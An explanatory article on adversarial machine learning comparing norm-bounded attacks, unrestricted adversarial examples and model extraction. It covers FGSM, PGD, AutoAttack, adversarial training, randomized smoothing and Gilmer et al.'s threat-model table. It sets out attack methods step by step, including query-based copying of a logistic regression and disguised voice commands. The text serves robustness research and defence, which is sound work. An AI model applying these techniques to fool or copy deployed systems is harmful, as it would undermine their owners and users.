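# Adversarial attacks that need not stay close to an original input, compared with norm-bounded attacks and model extraction

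## What does each of the three kinds of attack try to find?

Adversarial machine learning is the branch of computer science that studies attacks on machine-learning models and defences against them. A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on parameters, which are numbers that a training procedure has fitted to example data. An image classifier, for example, takes a picture and returns a label such as "bird" or "bicycle". It may label ordinary pictures very accurately and still mislabel one that an attacker designed to fool it.

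In 2004 researchers were already describing how spammers could get messages past a filter by adding harmless words. Research on such attacks grew into a large field after Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2014 that deep neural networks would mislabel a photograph after a change too small for a person to notice. As Brown, Carlini and colleagues observed in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018), most later studies had the same setup, in which the attacker starts from a picture with a known label and may alter it only slightly. But an attacker who just needs the model to give a certain output has no reason to accept that limit.

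All three attacks target a model that has already been trained, and none involves tampering with its training data. In a norm-bounded attack, the attacker looks for a small change to a given input, within a fixed distance, that produces the output they want. In an unrestricted attack, the attacker looks for any input that produces the output they want, whether or not it is close to an original. In model extraction, also called model stealing, the attacker sends inputs, records the outputs and uses them to build a copy of the model, which doesn't require the model to make an error.

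### Basic vocabulary

A model is a function f that turns an input x into an output f(x). For an image classifier, x is a list of pixel values, each of which is a feature of the input, and f(x) is a list of probabilities, one per label. The label with the highest probability is the prediction. The model computes these probabilities from raw scores called logits. With two classes, a single logit z is enough, and the logistic function σ turns it into a probability p = σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). A logit of 0 gives p = 0.5, the boundary between the classes. Anyone who sees p can recover z, since z = ln(p/(1 − p)).

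The loss L(f(x), y) measures how badly the model's output fits a label y. A common choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to y, so a confident mistake produces a large loss. The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss changes as each number feeding into it changes. Training uses the gradient with respect to the parameters to adjust them and reduce the loss. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) explains that an attacker can instead hold the parameters fixed and use the gradient with respect to the input to update the input.

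An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives one particular output. Papernot and colleagues divide targeted attacks into two kinds. In the first, the attacker adds a few speckles to an existing image of a digit until the network reads it as another digit. In the second, the attacker produces a field of speckles that was never a digit but that the network reads as one. They put the "fooling images" of Nguyen and colleagues, which people cannot recognise but networks label with confidence, in the second group because these images do not start from a source class.

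A threat model states the attacker's goal and also their access, meaning what they know and can do. With white-box access, the attacker knows the parameters and can compute gradients directly, while with black-box access they can only send inputs and read outputs. Papernot and colleagues also consider two intermediate cases, an attacker who holds similar training data but has never seen the network, and one who has recorded inputs and outputs but cannot choose new inputs. An attacker learns far more per query from a service that returns full probabilities than from one that returns only a label.

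### The three problems

In the norm-bounded problem, the attacker has an input x with correct label y and looks for a change δ:

> maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The double bars stand for a norm, a measure of size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single feature, the ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, and the so-called ℓ0 norm is the number of features changed. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) writes the same problem with a general set of allowed changes in place of the norm, and places it inside the training problem. The defender picks parameters that keep the loss low even when the attacker picks the worst allowed δ. If the loss stays low for every allowed change, no allowed attack can work, but this guarantees nothing about changes outside the set. Papernot and colleagues instead fix the wrong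 output first and then look for the smallest δ that produces it.

The norm bound limits how much an attacker can change an input, and it also provides the correct label for the changed input. That label is needed because an attack succeeds only if the model is wrong. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) states the usual assumption that the change is too small to alter the true class, so the original picture's label still applies. Without the bound, the original label can't be assumed to apply.

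In the unrestricted problem the attacker looks for a whole input:

> find x such that f(x) matches a target t, with, if wanted, a condition on what x shows

If there is no condition on the input x, the attacker can use any x, including static, and the result is called a fooling input. The attacker can look for one by minimising L(f(x), t) over all possible inputs, without an original input in the formula. If the condition is that people clearly see something other than what the model reports, the result is called an unrestricted adversarial example. Real attackers have different amounts of freedom, which one common classification divides into five grades, from making an imperceptible change to choosing any input.

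*Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) formally defines both unrestricted and norm-bounded adversarial examples. The definitions assume an oracle o, in practice a group of human judges, that gives the true label of any image in its domain O. An unrestricted adversarial example is any x in O that the model f labels incorrectly, so that o(x) ≠ f(x). A norm-bounded example must also lie within ε of a test image that has the same true label and that the model classifies correctly. Norm-bounded examples are therefore only some of the unrestricted ones, so a defence can stop all of those within its ε and still fail against the rest.

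Writers disagree about which inputs O includes. Song and colleagues mean images that look realistic to people. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) adopts their definition but allows any input with a recognisable class, realistic or not. Brown and colleagues count an attack on their bird-or-bicycle task only if all the human judges agree on the label and the model confidently gives the other one. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for having people evaluate such images, describes the literature's use of the term as loose, but its own definition requires an imperceptible change to a correctly classified original. This is nearly the opposite of Song and colleagues' meaning, since their images have no original. The broad sense is the useful one for a comparison with norm-bounded attacks, because under the narrow sense the two kinds of attack differ mainly in how they measure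 closeness.

In the extraction problem the unknown is a function:

> find a model g such that g(x) agrees with f(x) over many inputs x

The attacker chooses inputs x₁, …, xₘ, collects f(x₁), …, f(xₘ), and fits g to minimize the total loss between its answers and the recorded ones. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, a survey of attacks on data and models, still give essentially this formulation for current systems. How well g agrees with f depends on which inputs are tested. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, separately measured how often the two disagreed on a test set resembling the training data and on points drawn uniformly from the whole input space. They also note that a copy could predict the true labels better than the original and still match it poorly. Some attackers want an accurate model,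 while others want one that also reproduces the original's mistakes.

Norm-bounded and unrestricted attacks damage integrity, the correctness of the model's outputs. Extraction damages confidentiality, the secrecy of the model, and leaves the outputs unchanged, but it can lead to an attack on integrity. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes thieves, who want the model for its own value, from attackers on reconnaissance, who copy a model to study the copy with white-box access and then attack the original.

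All three formulas also apply to language models, where x is a text and f(x) gives probabilities for what comes next, but they apply less exactly. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) argues that a general-purpose language model has no single well-defined task to secure. Without such a task, there is often no agreed y, in which case "maximise the loss" has no fixed meaning.

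### One model, attacked three ways

A model with two input features, a and b, is small enough to attack by hand:

> p = σ(2a − b − 1)

The model predicts class 1 when p is above 0.5, which happens when 2a − b is greater than 1. Suppose the correct label is 1 exactly when a is greater than 0.5. At (0,0), the logit is −1 and p is about 0.27, so the model correctly predicts class 0.

The first attack, the norm-bounded one, can change each feature by up to ε = 0.2. The loss at (0,0) rises if a goes up or b goes down, so the attacker does best by raising a and lowering b by the full 0.2. At the resulting point, (0.2, −0.2), the logit is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4 and p is about 0.40. The model still predicts class 0, and no other allowed change does better, so the attack cannot succeed at this ε. Changing each feature by ε in these directions raises the logit by 3ε, because the absolute values of the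 weights 2 and −1 add up to 3. The predicted class therefore flips once ε exceeds 1/3. At (0.34, −0.34), for example, the logit is 0.02 and the model predicts class 1, while the true label is still 0.

The choice of norm changes the threshold. Under straight-line distance, the attacker moves in the direction (2, −1) and must go slightly more than 1/√5, or about 0.45. The assumption that the true label stays the same can also fail. With ε = 0.6, the attacker reaches (0.6, −0.6), where the model predicts class 1 with some confidence. The true label there is also 1, so the new prediction is correct and the attack has not caused an error.

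An unrestricted attack has no bound, so it can look for any input that gives p = 0.99. The logit must then be ln 99, or about 4.595, which any point on the line 2a − b = 5.595 achieves. Increasing a by one and b by two leaves the logit unchanged, so the line extends without limit, and (1000, 1994.405) is as good a solution as (2.7975, 0). The attack does not need to find the point nearest to (0, 0), which would require a change of 1.865 in each feature, more than nine times the earlier allowance of 0.2.

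Such a point may or may not be an error. At (2.7975, 0) the true label is 1, so the model is right, even though an attacker who only wanted a high score has succeeded. At (0, −5.595) the true label is 0 but the model gives class 1 a probability of 0.99, so this point is an unrestricted adversarial example. If a and b were measurements that never exceed 10 in practice, (1000, 1994.405) would not correspond to anything a person could label, but the model would still give class 1 a probability of 0.99.

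Extraction needs three queries. The attacker sends (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1), reads the probabilities 0.269, 0.731 and 0.119, and converts them to the logits −1, 1 and −2. The query at (0,0) gives the constant, −1. Raising a by one adds 2 to the logit, so the weight on a is 2; raising b by one subtracts 1, so the weight on b is −1. The copy is now exact, and the attacker can use it to work out that (0, −5.595) fools the original without another query. If the service had returned only the predicted class, no number of queries would have determined the parameters exactly, because σ(4a − 2b − 2) gives the same class as the original at every point.

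This model is an example of logistic regression, and the same arithmetic applies to published experiments on linear classifiers of this family. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the clean images, and 99% after a change of 0.25 to each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Much of this increase in errors comes from the number of features. The logit moves by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and an image of 784 pixels has 784 weights. If they had the same average size as in the two-feature model, 1.5, an ε of less than 0.001 would move the logit by a full unit.

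In the same paper, Goodfellow and colleagues tested a counterpart to the far-off point on the line by feeding 10,000 samples of random noise to several digit classifiers. They counted an error whenever a classifier gave some digit a probability above one half. A softmax regression, the many-class version of logistic regression, made this error on 59.8% of the samples, with an average confidence of 70.8% in those cases, even though nobody had searched for inputs that would fool it. This happens because a linear model tends to become more certain the further a point lies from the training data, and an attacker without a bound is free to use such points. The test counted a confident prediction of any digit as an error, but making a classifier predict a chosen digit takes more work.

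To extract a logistic regression with d features, an attacker must find d + 1 unknown parameters, and each query gives one equation. Tramèr and colleagues copied models of this kind trained on several data sets, using 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. At the prices Google then charged for predictions, extracting a model would have cost less than ten cents.

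Deep networks take away the exact solutions. The norm-bounded problem becomes a search over an irregular surface with many local peaks, which Mądry and colleagues climb in repeated gradient steps. For extraction, Jagielski and colleagues construct networks that nobody can copy exactly without a number of queries that grows exponentially with the network's width. The objects of the search stay the same:

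| | Norm-bounded attack | Unrestricted attack | Model extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Goal** | A wrong output near a given input | A chosen or wrong output from any input | A working copy of the model |
| **Object sought** | A change δ | An input x | A model g |
| **Constraint** | ‖δ‖ ≤ ε | None, or a condition on what x shows | Number of queries and detail of the answers |
| **Access** | White-box or black-box | White-box or black-box | Black-box |
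| **Measure of success** | Share of originals that the attacker can turn into errors within ε | Whether f(x) matches t; where x must show something, also what people see in it | Agreement between g and f, or g's accuracy on the task |

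## How do attacks and defences work when the input must stay close to an original?

Researchers required altered pictures to stay close to the originals largely to avoid asking people for labels. If an altered picture can keep its original's label, a program can score thousands of attacks without anyone looking at the pictures. Goodfellow and colleagues described training on such pictures as replacing the human labeller with a rule that copies labels from nearby points.

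Goodfellow and colleagues also gave a reason why a small change should not matter. Digital images often use 8 bits for each value, which discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the range. A classifier should not give different answers for two pictures that a camera would have stored as the same file. This argument covers only tiny changes, not the 0.25 per pixel that they used on handwritten digits. They justified the larger change by noting that each pixel roughly means "ink" or "no ink", and that people can still read the altered digits. Somebody still has to judge what people can see, but only once for a whole data set instead of once for each picture.

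### What the norms allow

Most experiments on norm-bounded attacks use three collections of labelled images. MNIST contains handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in a thousand classes. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Under the usual ℓ∞ limit for these pictures, the attacker may change each number by up to 8/255, or about 0.031.

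The usual ℓ2 limit on the same pictures is 0.5. An attacker could change one number by 0.5, or every number by 0.009, which is about two of the 255 brightness levels. The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ limits each allow changes that the other forbids. Changing every number by 8/255 gives a straight-line distance of about 1.74, which exceeds the ℓ2 limit, while a single change of 0.5 is about sixteen times the ℓ∞ limit. A model that withstands every attack within one limit may therefore fail within the other. An ℓ0 limit restricts how many changes an attacker makes but not the size of each. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) uses an ℓ0 limit of 20 on CIFAR-10.

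Researchers call the set of inputs within ε of the original a ball, although under the ℓ∞ norm it is a cube.

### Following the gradient inside the ball

The simplest attack takes one step. Goodfellow and colleagues called it the fast gradient sign method:

> x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and the sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 or −1. Each number in the input therefore moves by ε in the direction that raises the loss. The norm-bounded attack on the two-feature model was this step, which is the most damaging change in the ℓ∞ ball for any two-class linear model. In a deep network the gradient changes as the input moves, so the step only approximates the most damaging change, but it often works. With ε = 0.25, a deep network that Goodfellow and colleagues trained on MNIST misclassified 89.4% of the altered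 digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those wrong answers.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps and computes a new gradient after each one. For an ℓ∞ ball it works like this:

1. Choose a random starting point inside the ball.
2. Compute the gradient at that point and move every number by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If the new point lies outside the ball, replace it with the nearest point inside. This is the projection.
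4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, and keep the result.

If a colour value is originally 100 on the scale from 0 to 255, with ε = 8 and α = 2, it must stay between 92 and 108. If the random start puts it at 105 and the loss rises as the value rises, the next two steps take it to 107 and 109, and the projection brings it back to 108. If the gradient then changes sign because other values in the picture have changed, the following step lowers it to 106. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the attacker can project each number separately like this. Under the ℓ2 norm, projection shrinks the whole change to length ε while keeping its direction. In both cases, the attacker also keeps every number within the valid range for a picture.

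PGD may not find the worst point in the ball, because the loss has many local peaks. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at peaks that were far apart but had very similar losses, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not find points with much higher loss than PGD does, and that a model trained to withstand PGD will also withstand other gradient attacks. The evidence is experimental, and they acknowledged that isolated higher peaks could exist.

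### Why a failed attack proves little

If PGD fails, there may be no harmful change in the ball, or the search may have missed one. A model's robust accuracy is the share of test images it still classifies correctly under attack. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that any measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, because a stronger attack may succeed where the tested ones failed.

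Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many false reports of robustness to two features of ordinary PGD. One is the fixed step size, which each evaluator has to choose and which strongly affects the result. The other is the cross-entropy loss. When a model gives the correct label a probability extremely close to 1, the gradient of this loss becomes so small that a computer rounds it to zero, leaving PGD with no direction in which to change the input. A designer can cause this by multiplying all the logits by a large constant, which leaves every prediction unchanged and makes the model no more robust. On one published CIFAR-10 defence, Croce and Hein found that nearly every entry of the gradient was zero. When they divided the logits by a constant, the same attack gave a much more accurate measurement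 of robustness.

Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with settings that nobody has to tune. Two are versions of PGD that begin with a step of 2ε and check their progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the search has stalled, the program halves the step and restarts from the best point so far. One version uses cross-entropy. The other uses a loss built from differences between logits:

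> −(z_y − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

Here z_y is the logit of the correct label. Multiplying all the logits by a constant scales the numerator and denominator equally, so rescaling can no longer hide the gradient. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant of this loss, which tries nine wrong labels in turn. The third attack, FAB, is also white-box and searches for the smallest change that alters the prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and sends the model up to 5,000 queries per image, so it can succeed against a defence that only makes the gradients unreliable.

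Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. The difference can be large even for a model not designed to obstruct gradients. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that one CIFAR-10 model had a robust accuracy of 51.31% under 50 steps of PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack. An adaptive attack, which is designed for a particular defence, may reduce accuracy further.

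### Training against the worst change

Adversarial training is the defence that follows from Mądry and colleagues' min-max problem. With θ standing for the model's parameters, the problem is:

> minimise over θ the average, over examples (x, y), of max L(f_θ(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the altered images. For each batch of training images, the program runs PGD against the current parameters, then updates the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered images with their original labels. It attacks the next batch using the updated parameters. Danskin's theorem implies that, for smooth functions, the gradient at the worst-case change gives a direction that reduces the worst-case loss. Neural networks don't meet the theorem's conditions exactly, and PGD finds only an approximate worst case, but the adversarial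 loss fell steadily in practice.

On MNIST, with ε = 0.3, the resulting network classified 98.8% of clean digits correctly and 89.3% under the strongest attack that Mądry and colleagues tried. Accuracy was lower on CIFAR-10. With ε = 8/255, the network classified 87.3% of clean pictures correctly and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD, while a network of the same design reached 95.2% on clean pictures after ordinary training. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes gave every image the same label, even though ordinary training of the same networks worked.

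The usual ten attack steps multiply the compute needed for each training iteration by about nine, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Training with a single gradient sign step takes less compute, but the network can then learn to resist only that step. In an extreme case from *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, a network trained this way at 8/255 scored 84.89% on clean pictures and 0.00% under AutoAttack. The same failure occurs under the ℓ0 norm. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, plain one-step training left three networks with robust accuracies between 0.0% and 0.8%, while a one-step method that smooths the loss gave between 58.9% and 78.6%.

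### A guarantee from random noise

Adversarial training produces a model that known attacks fail to fool. Randomized smoothing instead guarantees that no change within a certain distance of the input will alter the model's label. A defender can apply it to any existing classifier. The smoothed classifier runs the existing one on many copies of the input, each with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and returns the most common label.

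Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker must move the input before this majority answer can change. Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy receives the most common label, and pB the probability that it receives the runner-up. The answer stays the same for every change whose ℓ2 length is below

> R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

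where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, because a standard normal variable falls below 1.28 nine times in ten, and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is therefore

> R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

A straight boundary between two classes shows where the formula comes from. If the input lies 0.64 from the boundary, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 carries it across one time in ten. If an attacker moves the input that 0.64 to the boundary, the noise carries it across half the time and the original class loses its majority. By the theorem, no boundary of another shape is worse for the defender given the same probabilities, so nobody can enlarge the radius without knowing more about the classifier.

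More noise does not always give a larger radius. If σ rises to 1 but the noise makes the picture so hard to classify that pA falls to 0.7 and pB rises to 0.3, R drops to about 0.52. The defender has to estimate these probabilities by sampling, so, as *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes, the guarantee holds only with high probability.

Cohen and colleagues certified a top-1 accuracy of 49% on ImageNet for changes of ℓ2 length below 0.5. At the common resolution of 224 × 224 pixels, an attacker who spread such a change evenly would alter each colour value by only about a third of one brightness level. But the 49% is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack within that limit, including future ones, whereas a score under AutoAttack is an upper bound that a stronger attack could lower.

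### How robust are the best models now?

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared its 186 adversarially trained models with the best models trained in the ordinary way. The leading entries were:

| Data set and limit | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best ordinary model, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
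| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

The top four entries on the leaderboard all use the method that *MeanSparse* (2024) describes. It takes an adversarially trained model and blocks small variations of each internal feature around its average, so that minor disturbances don't pass through the network. The newest model listed dates from 2024, so an unlisted model could be better.

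On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy has risen by about 30 percentage points since Mądry and colleagues reported 45.8%, even though AutoAttack is a harder test than the one they used. Robust models are still less accurate than ordinary ones on clean inputs. Part of the gap in the table exists because robust models often use weaker designs, but when Bunzel compared them with ordinary models of the same or a similar design, their clean accuracy was still lower by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

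Bartoldson and colleagues studied how far more computing power could raise robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. They trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of synthetic data and fitted curves to the results. Their best model, trained on 300 million synthetic images, reached 74%, then a record. They predicted from the curves that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. They estimated that reaching human performance with existing methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available. This is a long extrapolation, and a better training method would change it. The test itself also helps explain the 90% ceiling.

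### When distance and appearance disagree

Distance can overstate how much a picture has changed. If the left half of a 32 × 32 picture is black and the right half is white, shifting it one pixel to the right leaves it looking the same to a person. But one column of 32 pixels changes from white to black, so 96 numbers (three per pixel) each change by 1. The ℓ∞ distance is 1, about 32 times the usual limit, and the ℓ2 distance is about 9.8, almost 20 times the limit. A model could pass every test within these limits and still fail on the shifted picture.

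The opposite case, in which a change within the limit alters what the picture shows, does more harm to the method because it undermines the scoring. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, which changed the picture by an ℓ2 distance of 19. Random noise of the same size was imperceptible, so any ℓ2 limit that allows the noise also allows the pineapple. Mądry and colleagues gave a cruder example for the ℓ∞ norm: an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into the same uniform grey.

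A better distance measure would solve the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding a perfect one is as hard as classification itself. Under a perfect measure, any picture would be closer to every picture with the same true label than to any picture with a different label, so a program could classify any new picture correctly by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

When the distance measure is imperfect, defenders face a trade-off in choosing ε. If ε is small, the model's prediction may still change under larger perturbations that don't change the true label, which Tramèr and colleagues call excessive sensitivity. If ε is large, training forces the model to keep its prediction even where the true label has changed, which they call excessive invariance. In the two-feature example, a model that predicted class 0 everywhere within 0.6 of (0, 0) would be perfectly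 robust there, but wrong at (0.6, −0.6).

Tramèr and colleagues tested for this failure on MNIST, the one data set on which models had become robust to large changes. For each of 100 test digits, their program searched the training set for a digit of another class that was close to it after small shifts and rotations. The program then made the original more like that digit, staying within the allowed distance. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people labelled a mixture of altered and untouched digits, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new label.

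The researchers then took the images whose human label had changed and checked how often each model agreed with the new label. The last column below gives the lowest agreement among defended models, excluding those whose designers had not claimed robustness at that distance.

| Allowed change | People switched label, automatic attack | People switched label, hand-made | Undefended model agrees with people | Lowest agreement, defended models |
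|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, about 26 pixels on average | 55% | – | 80% | 38% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.3 | 21% | 26% | 33% | 0% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.4 | 37% | 88% | 51% | 8% |

People never changed their answers on untouched digits. The defended models did worse than the undefended one in every row, as the trade-off predicts. In a further experiment, networks agreed with people less when trained against larger changes. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training data helped, but networks trained against large changes still did worse than the undefended one.

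Even a mathematical guarantee offered no protection. One published model came with a proof that it would keep the correct test label on at least 87% of MNIST test digits under any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered digits it gave the original label 96% of the time, so the proof held up. But it agreed with the people's new labels on only 63% of those digits, and on 12% of the hand-made ones. The theorem guaranteed that the answer would not change, and the people's answers had changed. (Song and colleagues fooled certified classifiers in another way, with generated digits that did not start from an original.)

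These experiments used few images, and a change of 0.3 or 0.4 is far larger than the limits used for photographs. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues expected photographs to show the same effect only once models became robust enough. Bartoldson and colleagues found signs of it four years later. They showed people CIFAR-10 pictures that AutoAttack had altered by at most 8/255 to fool their best network, and estimated from this small study that about 10% no longer fitted their original labels. On the leaderboard, a model's answer to such a picture counts as wrong if it differs from the original label, even when a person would agree with the answer. A perfect score would therefore require giving some pictures labels that no longer fit, so the leading score of 75% is better compared with the human score of around 90% than with 100%.

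### Why researchers keep using the ball

Critics of the norm ball add that few real attackers have to stay inside it. Its defenders can accept this and still hold that robustness inside the ball is necessary, though not sufficient. A model has failed if a change that preserves the true label switches its answer to a wrong one, no matter who made the change or why. A model also can't be secure against all inputs if it fails on those near its own test images. Mądry and colleagues made a modest claim of this kind when they called robustness to well-defined attackers a stepping stone. The experiments on label-changing digits show that the argument applies only when ε is small enough to preserve the label, and the largest such ε differs from picture to picture.

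Limiting how far an input may change also makes defences easier to test. Because the limit was fixed and the scoring was automatic, Croce and Hein could test dozens of published defences in the same way and find the broken ones. This would have been far slower if people had had to label every altered picture. A fixed limit makes theorems possible too, since a proof needs an exact statement of what the attacker may do.

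Some evidence suggests that robustness near an original is connected with behaviour far from it. Salvatore and colleagues studied the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a particular class with more than 90% confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, this set extended in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, compared with roughly 10 to 20 for natural pictures of one class. A set that extends in so many dimensions includes much meaningless noise and passes close to almost any photograph, which would explain why a small change is usually enough to change the network's label. Across 18 networks, those with smaller sets had higher robust accuracy. This is a correlation, and even the most robust networks had sets far larger than those of natural pictures.

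Robust classifiers also disagree with people on clear pictures outside the norm ball. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested 17 robust ImageNet models on images they had generated to make other robust models disagree with one another. The 17 models agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

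## When does an attacker have no need to stay close to an original?

An attacker has to stay close to an original only if something in the situation forces them to. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for real products and services where this would be the case. They grouped attackers by the inputs that each is free to submit:

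| Attacker's freedom | What the attacker may submit | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input with changes that no person can detect | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input with any changes that keep its content | Pirated broadcast |
| Non-suspicious input | Any input that a person would take for a real one | Voice assistant |
| Content-constrained input | Any input that carries a certain content or does a certain job | Spam, malware |
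| Unconstrained input | Any input at all | Stolen phone |

Norm-bounded attacks fit the first row best, although pixel distance poorly predicts what people can detect. The attacker's freedom increases roughly from top to bottom, but a row does not always allow everything the row above it allows. For example, a spam message must contain its advertisement but can look as suspicious as the spammer likes, while a disguised voice command can be any sound that seems harmless.

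### Who picks the starting point?

An attack's place in the table depends partly on whether the attacker chooses the starting input. Earlier research on spam distinguished spammers who want to get one particular message through a filter from those who are happy with any message. The usual norm-bounded experiment resembles the first case, because the attacker is given a random test image and must make the model misclassify it.

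An attacker who can choose which inputs to submit may not need to alter any. They can submit ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. Adversarial training made Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network weaker against this attack. Given the networks' error rates on unaltered images, an attacker submitting random test images would need about 8 tries on average to find an error in the adversarially trained network and about 21 in the ordinary one.

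People without any training in machine learning attack models without staying close to an original input. Gilmer and colleagues searched Twitter for pictures that had fooled a phone app for recognising hot dogs. These included pictures of a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume.

Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, disagreed there with part of this argument. He thought the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find one, repeat it and use it against other models. The fast gradient sign method produces an error almost every time on most undefended models, so it is far more useful to an attacker than a one-in-21 chance of an error. His objection assumes that the attacker can compute a gradient on the target model, or on a similar model whose errors may carry over to the target.

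### Who is watching?

The need to stay close to an original also depends on whether a person will see the input, and what that person wants. Viewers of a pirated boxing match want the pirate to succeed. The pirate has to get past a program that compares streams with the copyrighted broadcast, and viewers will accept a cropped picture, a wide border or a film of a television screen as long as they can follow the fight. When someone posts intimate pictures to harass another person, the viewers are neutral, and the attacker only needs them to recognise the victim. In both cases the changes can be obvious, but they must leave the content recognisable.

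The attacker may also need to avoid alerting a person. In the voice-assistant scenario, the attacker hides a command in a voicemail or a television advertisement so that a device in someone's home unlocks a door or buys something. This scenario also assumes that someone is in the room listening and that the device does not confirm the command aloud. A spoken reply would alert the listener anyway, so the attacker would gain little by disguising the sound. Researchers have built commands that sound like meaningless noise to people, and others that are 99% similar to a clean recording. A brief noise may arouse more or less suspicion than a slightly odd recording, depending on where the device is.

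Gilmer and colleagues give a second example with an opponent, in which a group of people are banned from an area that has face-recognition cameras and human guards. Any member of the group can try to get in wearing any disguise that looks like a real, mostly uncovered face. The guards do not know the banned faces, so they have nothing to compare the disguise with.

Spammers and malware authors need not stay close to an original because they care mainly about what they deliver. Some spammers compose an entire image from scratch to carry their text, so that filters will misread it. Malware must still run and do its damage, but its author can rewrite everything else, and sophisticated authors already encrypt the harmful part and randomise the code that decrypts it. No person needs to look at the file. Spam and malware attacks also continue for years, with filter owners retraining on the latest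 attacks and attackers changing their methods in response, whereas the usual experiment has a single round.

A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone has nobody watching, so they can hold up anything that opens its face-recognition lock, limited only by what they can physically build and what the phone's sensors can register. Someone extracting a model has similar freedom, since they can use any input that produces an informative output. Attacks on biometric locks and on the image hashes that platforms use to recognise banned pictures have their own search methods.

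Success in these scenarios does not depend on a person comparing the input with an original. The norm bound, in contrast, measures the difference between the two.

### The stop-sign argument

Gilmer and colleagues could not find a compelling case in which an attacker needed to make an indistinguishable change. They also reviewed the examples used to motivate research on norm-bounded defences, and found that in each one the attacker had an easier option or more freedom than the norm allows.

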